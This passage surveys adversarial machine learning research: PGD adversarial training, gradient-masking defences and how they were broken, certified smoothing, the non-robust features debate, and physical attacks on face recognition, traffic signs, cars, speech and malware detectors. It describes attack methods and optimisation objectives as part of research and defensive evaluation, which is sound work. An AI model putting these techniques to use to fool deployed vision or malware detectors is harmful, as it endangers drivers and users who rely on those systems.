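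The loss has many separate peaks around each image, and PGD might have missed the highest. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, since PGD could have missed a rare peak that gradients don't lead to.

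Training alternates between the two problems. For CIFAR-10, each round altered the training images with seven PGD steps of size 2 within an L∞ bound of 8 (out of 255) and then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. That takes seven extra gradient calculations for every weight update. The resulting network had these accuracies on the test set:

| Attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
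|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss with PGD, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an identical network with separate adversarial training | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a normally trained network | 86.0% |

The same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, about eight percentage points higher than after adversarial training. Ordinary networks have almost no accuracy under strong attacks within this bound, so 45.8% is a large improvement, though Mądry and colleagues called it "far from satisfactory". The transfer results also show that a weak test can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Someone who tried only examples made for a normally trained network would have concluded that attacks hardly affected this one.

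On MNIST, a network trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), with changes to each pixel limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, had an accuracy of 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts. Two further experiments showed that the method needs a large enough network and a strong enough attack during training. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. Networks trained only against the fast gradient sign method with a large limit on pixel changes learned to recognise the few kinds of perturbation it produces, and had no resistance to PGD.

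### Gradient masking

Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7, using only the fast gradient sign method as the attack. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be that robust, and the high accuracy reflected a failure of the attack.

*Gradient masking* occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defence papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly,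 within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of gradient masking and a way around each. Some defences pass the image through an operation with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, which rounds numbers. If the operation is g and the classifier is f, the attacker wants the gradient of f(g(x)). Since compression changes the image little, g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can run the real compression when computing the output but treat g(x) as equal to x when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps of the attack.

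Other defences change the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice is misleading for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The remaining defences run long chains of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. If such a defence repaints each image to look like its training data, the attacker can limit the search to images that already look like that. The repainting then changes nothing and can be left out of the gradient calculation.

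| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros), with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (repainting with a generative model), CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
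| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The resizing defence's designers had considered an attack over all the random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible, but an attack that averaged over a sample of those choices succeeded. Adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of nearly 50%, and adding thermometer encoding lowered it to 30%. The encoding's developers had trained the network on examples from an attack that the encoding had weakened.

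Athalye and colleagues list results that a tester should expect, and treat their absence as a warning sign. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker who knows the weights (white-box) should do better than one who doesn't (black-box). Success should rise with the bound on the perturbation and reach 100% when there is no bound. Random search shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Thermometer encoding failed the second check in its designers' own evaluation, where accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack and 67% against examples transferred from another network.

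### Thirteen more defences

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one using existing tools. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

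k-Winners-Take-All is a good example because it masks gradients on purpose. In each layer the network keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. The tiniest change in the image can alter which outputs are the largest, so the loss jumps from one flat level to another and the gradient describes only the level the image is currently on. For a version with adversarial training, the designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps and shows the overall slope. After 100 steps of this attack the accuracy was 0.16%, so here too an added defence had destroyed the benefit of adversarial training.

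*The Odds are Odd* detects adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking whether the logits change more than they would for an ordinary picture. It catches images made with PGD, which tends to produce unusually high confidence, and with the original Carlini-Wagner attack, which stops so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the label. Averaging over the noise would not have been enough to evade the detector, so Tramèr and colleagues also picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered their image until its logits matched those of that picture. This combined attack fooled the classifier every time with a detection rate of 0%, compared with the 71.4% that *The Odds are Odd* had reported.

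Another defence combined three networks and four scores with random sampling. When Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly sent it the same unaltered image, it gave a wrong label 5 to 10% of the time by chance, so an attacker could succeed just by resubmitting an image.

Tramèr and colleagues' attacks worked against all thirteen defences they tested. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show that every published defence is worthless, and they say that some of the techniques may still have value in another form. But they didn't select defences according to whether the attacks worked, and the designers of all but one defence acknowledged that the attacks were effective (the one exception did not reply). The paper's main conclusion is that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence fails for its own reasons, which someone has to work out. Standard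 collections of strong attacks, such as AutoAttack, can catch many weak defences but don't replace that work.

### Randomized smoothing and certified radii

All these results depend on which attacks researchers tried. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a certain distance can change the label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave such a proof for a method that works with any classifier, including networks too large for other proofs.

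The method makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, and has the classifier label them all. The most frequent label is the answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

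where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

A perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and for small r the old and new clouds largely overlap. Among classifiers with the same p_A and p_B, the worst case for the defender is one whose boundaries are flat and at right angles to the perturbation. In that case p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) while p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting the two equal and solving for r gives the formula. Because the formula covers the worst case, the proof does not depend on the network's weights.

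The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, adaptive or not, but it ensures only that the label won't change, and the original label may be wrong. It applies to one image at a time, and images near a boundary get a small radius or none. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the defender estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8σ. A larger σ would extend it, but more noise makes the images harder to classify. Labelling one image also takes thousands of runs of the network.

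The radius is also an L2 distance, which converts to a small L∞ bound, the kind most benchmarks use. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.64, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by only about 3/255. Over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the change is about 0.4/255, less than one brightness step.

An attacker can also leave the certified region. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues as an adaptive attack on certified defences. The attack makes changes that are large in norm but smooth enough to look natural, chosen so that the system gives the altered image both a wrong label and a certificate. The theorem behind the certificate still holds, because it only covers images close to the one the system receives.

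*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and concludes that none yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and gives little protection against kinds of perturbation absent from training.

### Linearity and high-dimensional geometry

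Researchers also disagreed about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and Carlini and Wagner found some support for this. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the logit of the target label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Thermometer encoding tried to use the theory by making networks less linear, and by itself it seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 50%. Under the attack by Athalye and colleagues, accuracy fell to 0%, no better than an ordinary network. This removed what had looked like good evidence for the linearity argument but didn't refute it, since the encoded network may have remained linear enough to be vulnerable.

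One geometric explanation attributes adversarial examples to the number of input dimensions. Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution in n dimensions and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, however the errors are arranged. This distance doesn't depend on n, while the length of a typical input is about √n. For n = 3,072, that length is about 55, so a change of about 4% of it can cause an error for at least half of all inputs. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Justin Gilmer and others, made a similar argument for points on two concentric spheres.

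Photographs aren't distributed like Gaussian noise, so the numbers don't apply directly to them. Adversarial training is also hard to explain by the error rate alone, because it raised the ordinary error rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.8% to 12.7% but made errors much harder to reach.

### The relabelled-data experiment

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the data. They defined a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for every image, meaning E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] is still positive. A dog's ears, for example, are a useful and robust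 feature. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that ordinary photographs also contain many useful features that are not robust, such as patterns too faint for people to see. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns as readily as ears, and an attacker can fool it by changing them into patterns that really do predict the wrong class.

To test this, they built a training set in which only the non-robust features point to the given label:

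1. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and chose a target class, say "cat".
2. They perturbed the image slightly until a normally trained network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They saved the perturbed image with the label "cat" and repeated the procedure for the whole training set.
4. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

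The new network was trained on perturbed images labelled with their target classes, and to a person those labels look wrong. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of one network, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them. With random target classes, it classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for an ordinary network.

In another version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". Visible features predicted the training labels perfectly, and a network that relied on them would call every real dog a cat. The network trained on these images still scored 43.7% on the unaltered test images. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with fixed targets and 96.6% after ordinary training.

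They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. They then gave the altered picture the training image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures had considerable robust accuracy. When they used a normally trained network to alter the pictures instead, the network trained on the results had almost no robustness.

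The theory also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar data should pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues made the relabelled images with a network design called ResNet-50, then trained five designs on them. Adversarial examples from ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

The main objection is that the perturbations may have carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. That is a substantial share, but it leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection also doesn't apply well to the version with fixed targets, where each image's dominant robust features would lead a classifier to the wrong answer.

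The response *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggested that the new network might have merely copied the old one through its answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't be recovering the old one's weights. If it instead recovers the old one's features, and these work on real photographs, the result is what the theory predicts.

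*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) limited the theory's scope by constructing adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network can't learn anything useful. These seem to be defects of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and pointed out that it fits their account of transfer, since examples that don't rely on shared features shouldn't transfer. The relabelling experiment therefore shows that many perturbations contain information about the target class, but not that all adversarial examples arise this way.

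Later work has mostly asked what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than invisible patterns peculiar to the dataset. A network that relies heavily on such a detail is easy to fool because an attacker has to change so little. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are generally useful. Ilyas and colleagues had measured usefulness by how well a feature predicts labels, but the 2023 paper argues that useful features should also let a network learn good general representations of images.

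*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) revisits Nakkiran's examples and calls them *adversarial bugs*, meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights that an attacker can exploit without adding or removing any feature of the data. On this view, a single network can be vulnerable both to these attacks and to attacks that do add or remove features.

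## Physical objects, sound and malware, and the case against small perturbations, 2016–2022

### Printed photographs

A norm bound on pixel changes describes an attacker who can edit the file a classifier receives. An attacker trying to fool a camera can only change what is in front of it, and the lens, lighting and viewing angle then alter the image in ways the attacker doesn't control. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether tiny perturbations survive these alterations.

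Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, a classifier whose weights they had. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let a program straighten the photo and crop each picture from it. They compared three attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The basic iterative method takes many small steps, like projected gradient descent without the random start. The least-likely-class method also takes many steps, but towards the label that the network considers least probable, so that it might mistake a dog for an airplane.

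| Attack, on 102 randomly chosen images each | Accuracy on the altered files | Accuracy on photos of the printouts | Share of successful attacks that printing and photographing undid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

On photos of unaltered printouts, accuracy was between 71% and 80%, so the camera caused some errors by itself. The attack that was strongest on files weakened the most when its images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks depend on fine adjustments between pixels, which this process destroys. They also tested only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. The network then correctly classified just 5.1% of the photos of fast gradient sign images, but 87.5% of the photos of least-likely-class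 images, which was higher than for randomly chosen images. High confidence on the file was therefore a poor sign that an attack would survive being printed and photographed.

The researchers did nothing to help the perturbations survive, so an attacker who planned for the camera could expect to do better. But they held the phone almost straight above the page in ordinary indoor light, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that printed examples seemed to work only in such limited settings. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and found that printing destroyed ordinary perturbations. Attacks that computed the loss from the network's predictions for the photographed printouts reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, within the same limits on pixel changes, although the same pictures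 worked poorly when the network received them as files.

### Spectacle frames against face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues gave up the restriction to tiny changes. They could fool a face-recognition network by editing an image file, changing each pixel of the face by 1.7 on average. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, enough to hide such a change, and nobody can repaint a face that precisely. So they changed only the colours of a pair of spectacle frames, which cover about 6.5% of the image, and changed them as much as necessary.

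An algorithm searched for a colour pattern that minimised the sum of three terms. The first was the classifier's loss for the desired identity, summed over many photographs of the wearer so that the pattern would not depend on a single pose. The second penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly. The third penalised colours the printer couldn't produce. For each pixel, it multiplied the distances between the pixel's colour and every printable colour, so the product was zero if the colour was printable. The algorithm also shifted and rotated the frames slightly at every step, because glasses move on the nose. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

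Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. They tested two networks they had trained themselves, one to recognise ten people and the other 143. When a wearer only wanted to avoid recognition, the frames worked in 80% to 100% of the images. The 80% rate was for a man who had worn glasses in his training photographs and needed larger frames that covered 10% of the image.

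Attempts to impersonate a particular person had uneven results. One researcher passed as the actor John Malkovich in every image and as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88%. Two others passed as Clive Owen and Colin Powell in only 16%. Rejecting matches below a minimum probability cut the Jovovich rate to 48% and the Owen and Powell rates to zero. Such a threshold is therefore a useful defence against weak impersonations, although it didn't stop the Malkovich one.

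### Optimising over many viewpoints

Spectacles sit in roughly the same place in front of a camera, whereas most objects can appear at any distance and angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes of viewpoint in the attacker's optimisation problem. This was the first use of Expectation over Transformation, the averaging method that Athalye later turned against defences that alter images at random. For an original object x and a target label y\*, the attacker looks for an altered version x′ that solves

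$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Each t is a transformation the attacker expects, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or camera noise, and the attacker draws it from the distribution T. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label after the transformation. The second penalises visible differences between the original and the altered object, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

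For a solid object, x′ is the pattern of colours on its surface and t is a program that renders the object from a random viewpoint. With the viewpoint and lighting fixed, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, which makes the gradient easy to calculate. At every step, the attacker renders a batch of 40 views, averages their gradients and adjusts the colours. A pattern that works from only one side improves the average result only slightly, because it helps in only a few of the views.

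Athalye and colleagues had a plastic turtle made on a colour 3D printer, with a pattern designed to make Inception v3 label it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the network called it a rifle in 82%, something else that was wrong in 16%, and a turtle in 2%. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59% and kept its correct label in 10%. Robustness has a price, since a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger perturbation. (Image-scaling attacks exploit a transformation instead, by hiding a picture that appears only after resizing.)

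### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used similar averaging against road signs. They objected that computer-generated transformations miss some physical effects, so they also photographed real signs at various distances, at various angles and in different light. Their attack minimises

$$\lambda \, \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\left(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\right)\right]$$

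where each xᵢ is a picture of the sign, Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation δ to fit that picture, and J is the loss for the target label. NPS is the penalty for unprintable colours that Sharif and colleagues introduced. The mask M contains ones where stickers may go and zeros elsewhere, which keeps the changes on the sign and off the background. To place the mask, the researchers first let the attack use the whole sign with a penalty that favours few changed pixels. They noted where the changes gathered, and then recomputed the perturbation for stickers in those places.

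They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Their classifier for American signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 pictures. The margin was thin from some positions, such as 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the probabilities were 37% for the speed limit and 31% for the stop sign. Stickers that imitated lettered graffiti worked in only two thirds of the pictures. They also filmed the first set of stickers from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier mistook the sign for the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, mistook it for a speed limit in 87.5% of frames.

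The researchers had built both classifiers, knew their weights and cropped the sign out of every picture by hand. With random cropping, the success rates for still pictures fell to 70% and 60%. A car's software also has to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. Jiajun Lu and others had reported in 2017 that the detectors then in use resisted altered signs, though Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to the YOLO detector.

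### A patch for any scene

The frames and stickers were designed for a particular face or sign. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed patch that works in any scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else the camera will see. The patch p solves

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after rotating and scaling it by t. The average runs over many unrelated photographs as well as many positions, which forces the patch to succeed regardless of the background. Nothing in the formula limits how far its pixels may differ from those they cover.

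In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a sticker-sized patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They explain that a photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to detect the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective.

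A patch trained on four networks also fooled a fifth. But a printed patch fooled another developer's phone app only when the patch filled a large part of the picture, possibly in part because Brown and colleagues had not optimised the colours for printing. They argued that an attacker doesn't need an invisible perturbation, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and people who do notice a patch may take it for art.

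### Tests on commercial cars

For several years, researchers tested such attacks almost entirely on academic classifiers and detectors. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried them on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Since they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the stickers against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They ran 30 tests, each a different combination of attack, public detector, car and type of sign.

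The attacks succeeded in only two of the 30 tests (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, and each attack worked on all three runs. One was the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, for which the earlier transfer rate was only 18.9%. A commercial product can therefore be easier to fool than an academic model, but success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

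Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are five such moments and the attack has an independent 80% chance of working at each, it hides the sign throughout with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one detection is enough. Even with a 20% chance at each moment, this attacker succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

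When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks on this basis, the success rates of some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. Yet memory can't explain all the attacks' failures on the road, because the one car they fooled does remember stop signs and the car without a memory resisted every attack. Much of the rest is probably because the attacks transferred poorly to unknown software. The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny car-park roof, and Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code.

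### Hidden voice commands

In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and others produced sounds that phones recognised as spoken commands but that people heard as unintelligible noise. A speech recogniser reduces a recording to a short list of acoustic features. The researchers computed the features of a spoken command and then generated a sound with similar features that lacked much of what a human listener relies on. Their only condition was that a bystander should not understand the command, so they did not need to start with a harmless recording and limit how far they changed it.

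A later attack altered an ordinary recording so that a program transcribed it as something else, although Gilmer and colleagues report that the result was 99% similar to the original. By the standards of image research, this is the better attack. Gilmer and colleagues question whether it would arouse less suspicion in a living room than a brief burst of noise, and say the answer depends on where the device is. They also point out that an assistant that confirms commands aloud would reveal either attack. Confirming each command is therefore a defence that leaves the speech recogniser unchanged. Later attackers also hid instructions for language models in sound.

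### Malware that must still run

Malware detectors are difficult to attack because the attacker must turn a change in the classifier's input into a working program. A detector usually converts a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. An attacker can use the gradient to find a list that the detector accepts, but there may be no program that has exactly those features and still does its harmful work. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by only adding objects to PDF files.

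In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020), Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues gave a general description of attacks that alter actual programs. The programs make up the "problem space", and the lists of features that the classifier receives make up the "feature space". An attack in the problem space has to meet four conditions: the attacker has a practical way to make the change, the program behaves as before, it looks plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change survives preprocessing, such as the removal of unused code. Changing real code can also add features that the attacker didn't intend. If a borrowed piece of code needs two other functions to compile, the features of those functions are added too. Some of them may make the program look more suspicious, so the attacker has to judge a change by its total effect.

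Pierazzi and colleagues applied this to Android apps. Their program cut pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true when the app runs. The malicious behaviour stays the same, but the added code changes the features that the detector uses. In experiments with about 170,000 apps, they evaded the well-known detector DREBIN and a version hardened by spreading its weights more evenly. Evading the hardened version matters more, because it was designed to resist attackers who can change only a limited number of features.

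### Five kinds of attacker constraint

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of defences against small perturbations, often claiming that they improved security. Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues asked which real attacker would accept the limits that these researchers assumed. They distinguished five sets of limits, which differ in how much the attacker may change and who chooses the starting point.

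| Constraint | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | A television advert that gives orders to a voice assistant |
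| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam that must contain its advert, malware that must run |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The boxing match example shows why invisibility matters so little. The pirate has to show that particular match, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. A spammer has even more freedom and can write the whole message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undetected for longer and be easier to deny, but an attacker who prefers a subtle change can still use an obvious one if the subtle one fails.

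### The standard game and its critics

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that in well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random test image and may add any perturbation with a norm up to ε. They concluded that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

They examined the examples that such papers gave as motivation. An attacker who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines can spray or cover the number plate, which also prevents a clerk from reading it in the photograph. An intruder at a guarded entrance would prefer a good mask to printed glasses, because the mask might fool the guard too. Making a classifier resistant to small perturbations does not stop any of these simpler attacks.

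The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but gives a large distance in every norm. Two pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different. Raising the limit ε doesn't help, because it allows obvious changes along with subtle ones.

Another objection concerns the *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits a random, unaltered image and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. Many defences make this attack more likely to succeed. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial training used by Mądry and colleagues more than doubles its success rate.

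Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background around each digit, by any amount, accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error. The results show that robustness within the limit gave little or no protection against these larger changes, even though a person could still read the digits. They don't refute the claim by Mądry and colleagues, because both attacks exceed the limit.

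They advised starting with a real system and the attacks people already use on it, and testing defences on kinds of change that the developers had left out of training. They preferred this to worst-case attacks within a norm bound because those are so hard to carry out well that published robustness figures had repeatedly turned out wrong.

### A necessary condition and a question about learning

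Small perturbations are a useful test partly because a change that nobody can see also preserves a picture's content, so a classifier that fails on invisible changes can't withstand every content-preserving change. The correct answers are also known for small perturbations, while nobody has a formula for whether a picture "still shows the same content". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had chosen the norm bound as a toy problem for this reason and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions train directly on the norm-bounded attack and have not carried over. That is a serious objection to using the test as a measure of security, but it doesn't refute the argument that a classifier must pass the test to withstand all content-preserving changes. That argument applies only where an attacker can set pixel values, since a perturbation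 that no printer or camera can reproduce doesn't threaten a car.

Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors in the paper itself. He objected to treating errors on ordinary test images as equivalent to errors that an attacker can find at will. The fast gradient sign method reliably finds errors in a tiny part of the space of all images, and the same images often fool other models. Developers should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present and weight the two error rates accordingly. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. That threshold depends on the attack used, because a stronger attack would lower the defended model's accuracy and raise the threshold.

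Small perturbations also raise the scientific question of why a network that classifies photographs well changes its answer when the picture hardly changes. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this as a reason to study them and suggested that researchers state it openly instead of appealing to security. The relabelled-data experiment that Ilyas and colleagues published the next year used small perturbations to find out which patterns a network learns, which is useful to know whether or not anyone would attack a classifier that way.

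### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues argued mainly from plausible scenarios. In 2022 *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and technology companies, added evidence from practice. It presented three case studies of machine-learning systems in use and reviewed recent papers from the leading security conferences. One case study examined phishing pages that had caused difficulty for a security company's detector, which compares the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, blurring or covering parts of a company's logo. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that real attackers usually rely on cheap tactics and knowledge of the target rather than optimisation, and that companies have therefore given defences against gradient attacks a low priority. They recommended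 that researchers include the attacker's costs in the threat model.

Three case studies can't establish how rare gradient attacks are. The researchers might never have seen a phishing page that the detector confidently classed as legitimate, and attackers could change their methods if the simpler ones stopped working. But the finding is consistent with the history of spam, where senders misspelled words and added innocent ones without calculating a gradient. It also means a defence tested only against optimised perturbations may be untested against the attacks its users are most likely to encounter.

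## Standard robustness benchmarks for images, 2019–2026

### Why published figures could not be compared

In 2019, two papers could report robust accuracy on the same images with the same norm bound and still not be comparable, because the researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack, including its loss, step size and number of steps. A badly chosen attack fools the model on fewer images, which makes the defence look better. Some researchers also attacked only part of the test set.

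In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 networks from 35 papers with one fixed set of attacks. Of the 49 networks without random components, all but one had lower accuracy under attack than published, and 13 were lower by more than ten percentage points. The ranking also changed. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a published 68.7% to 36.45%, which put it below the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, which fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

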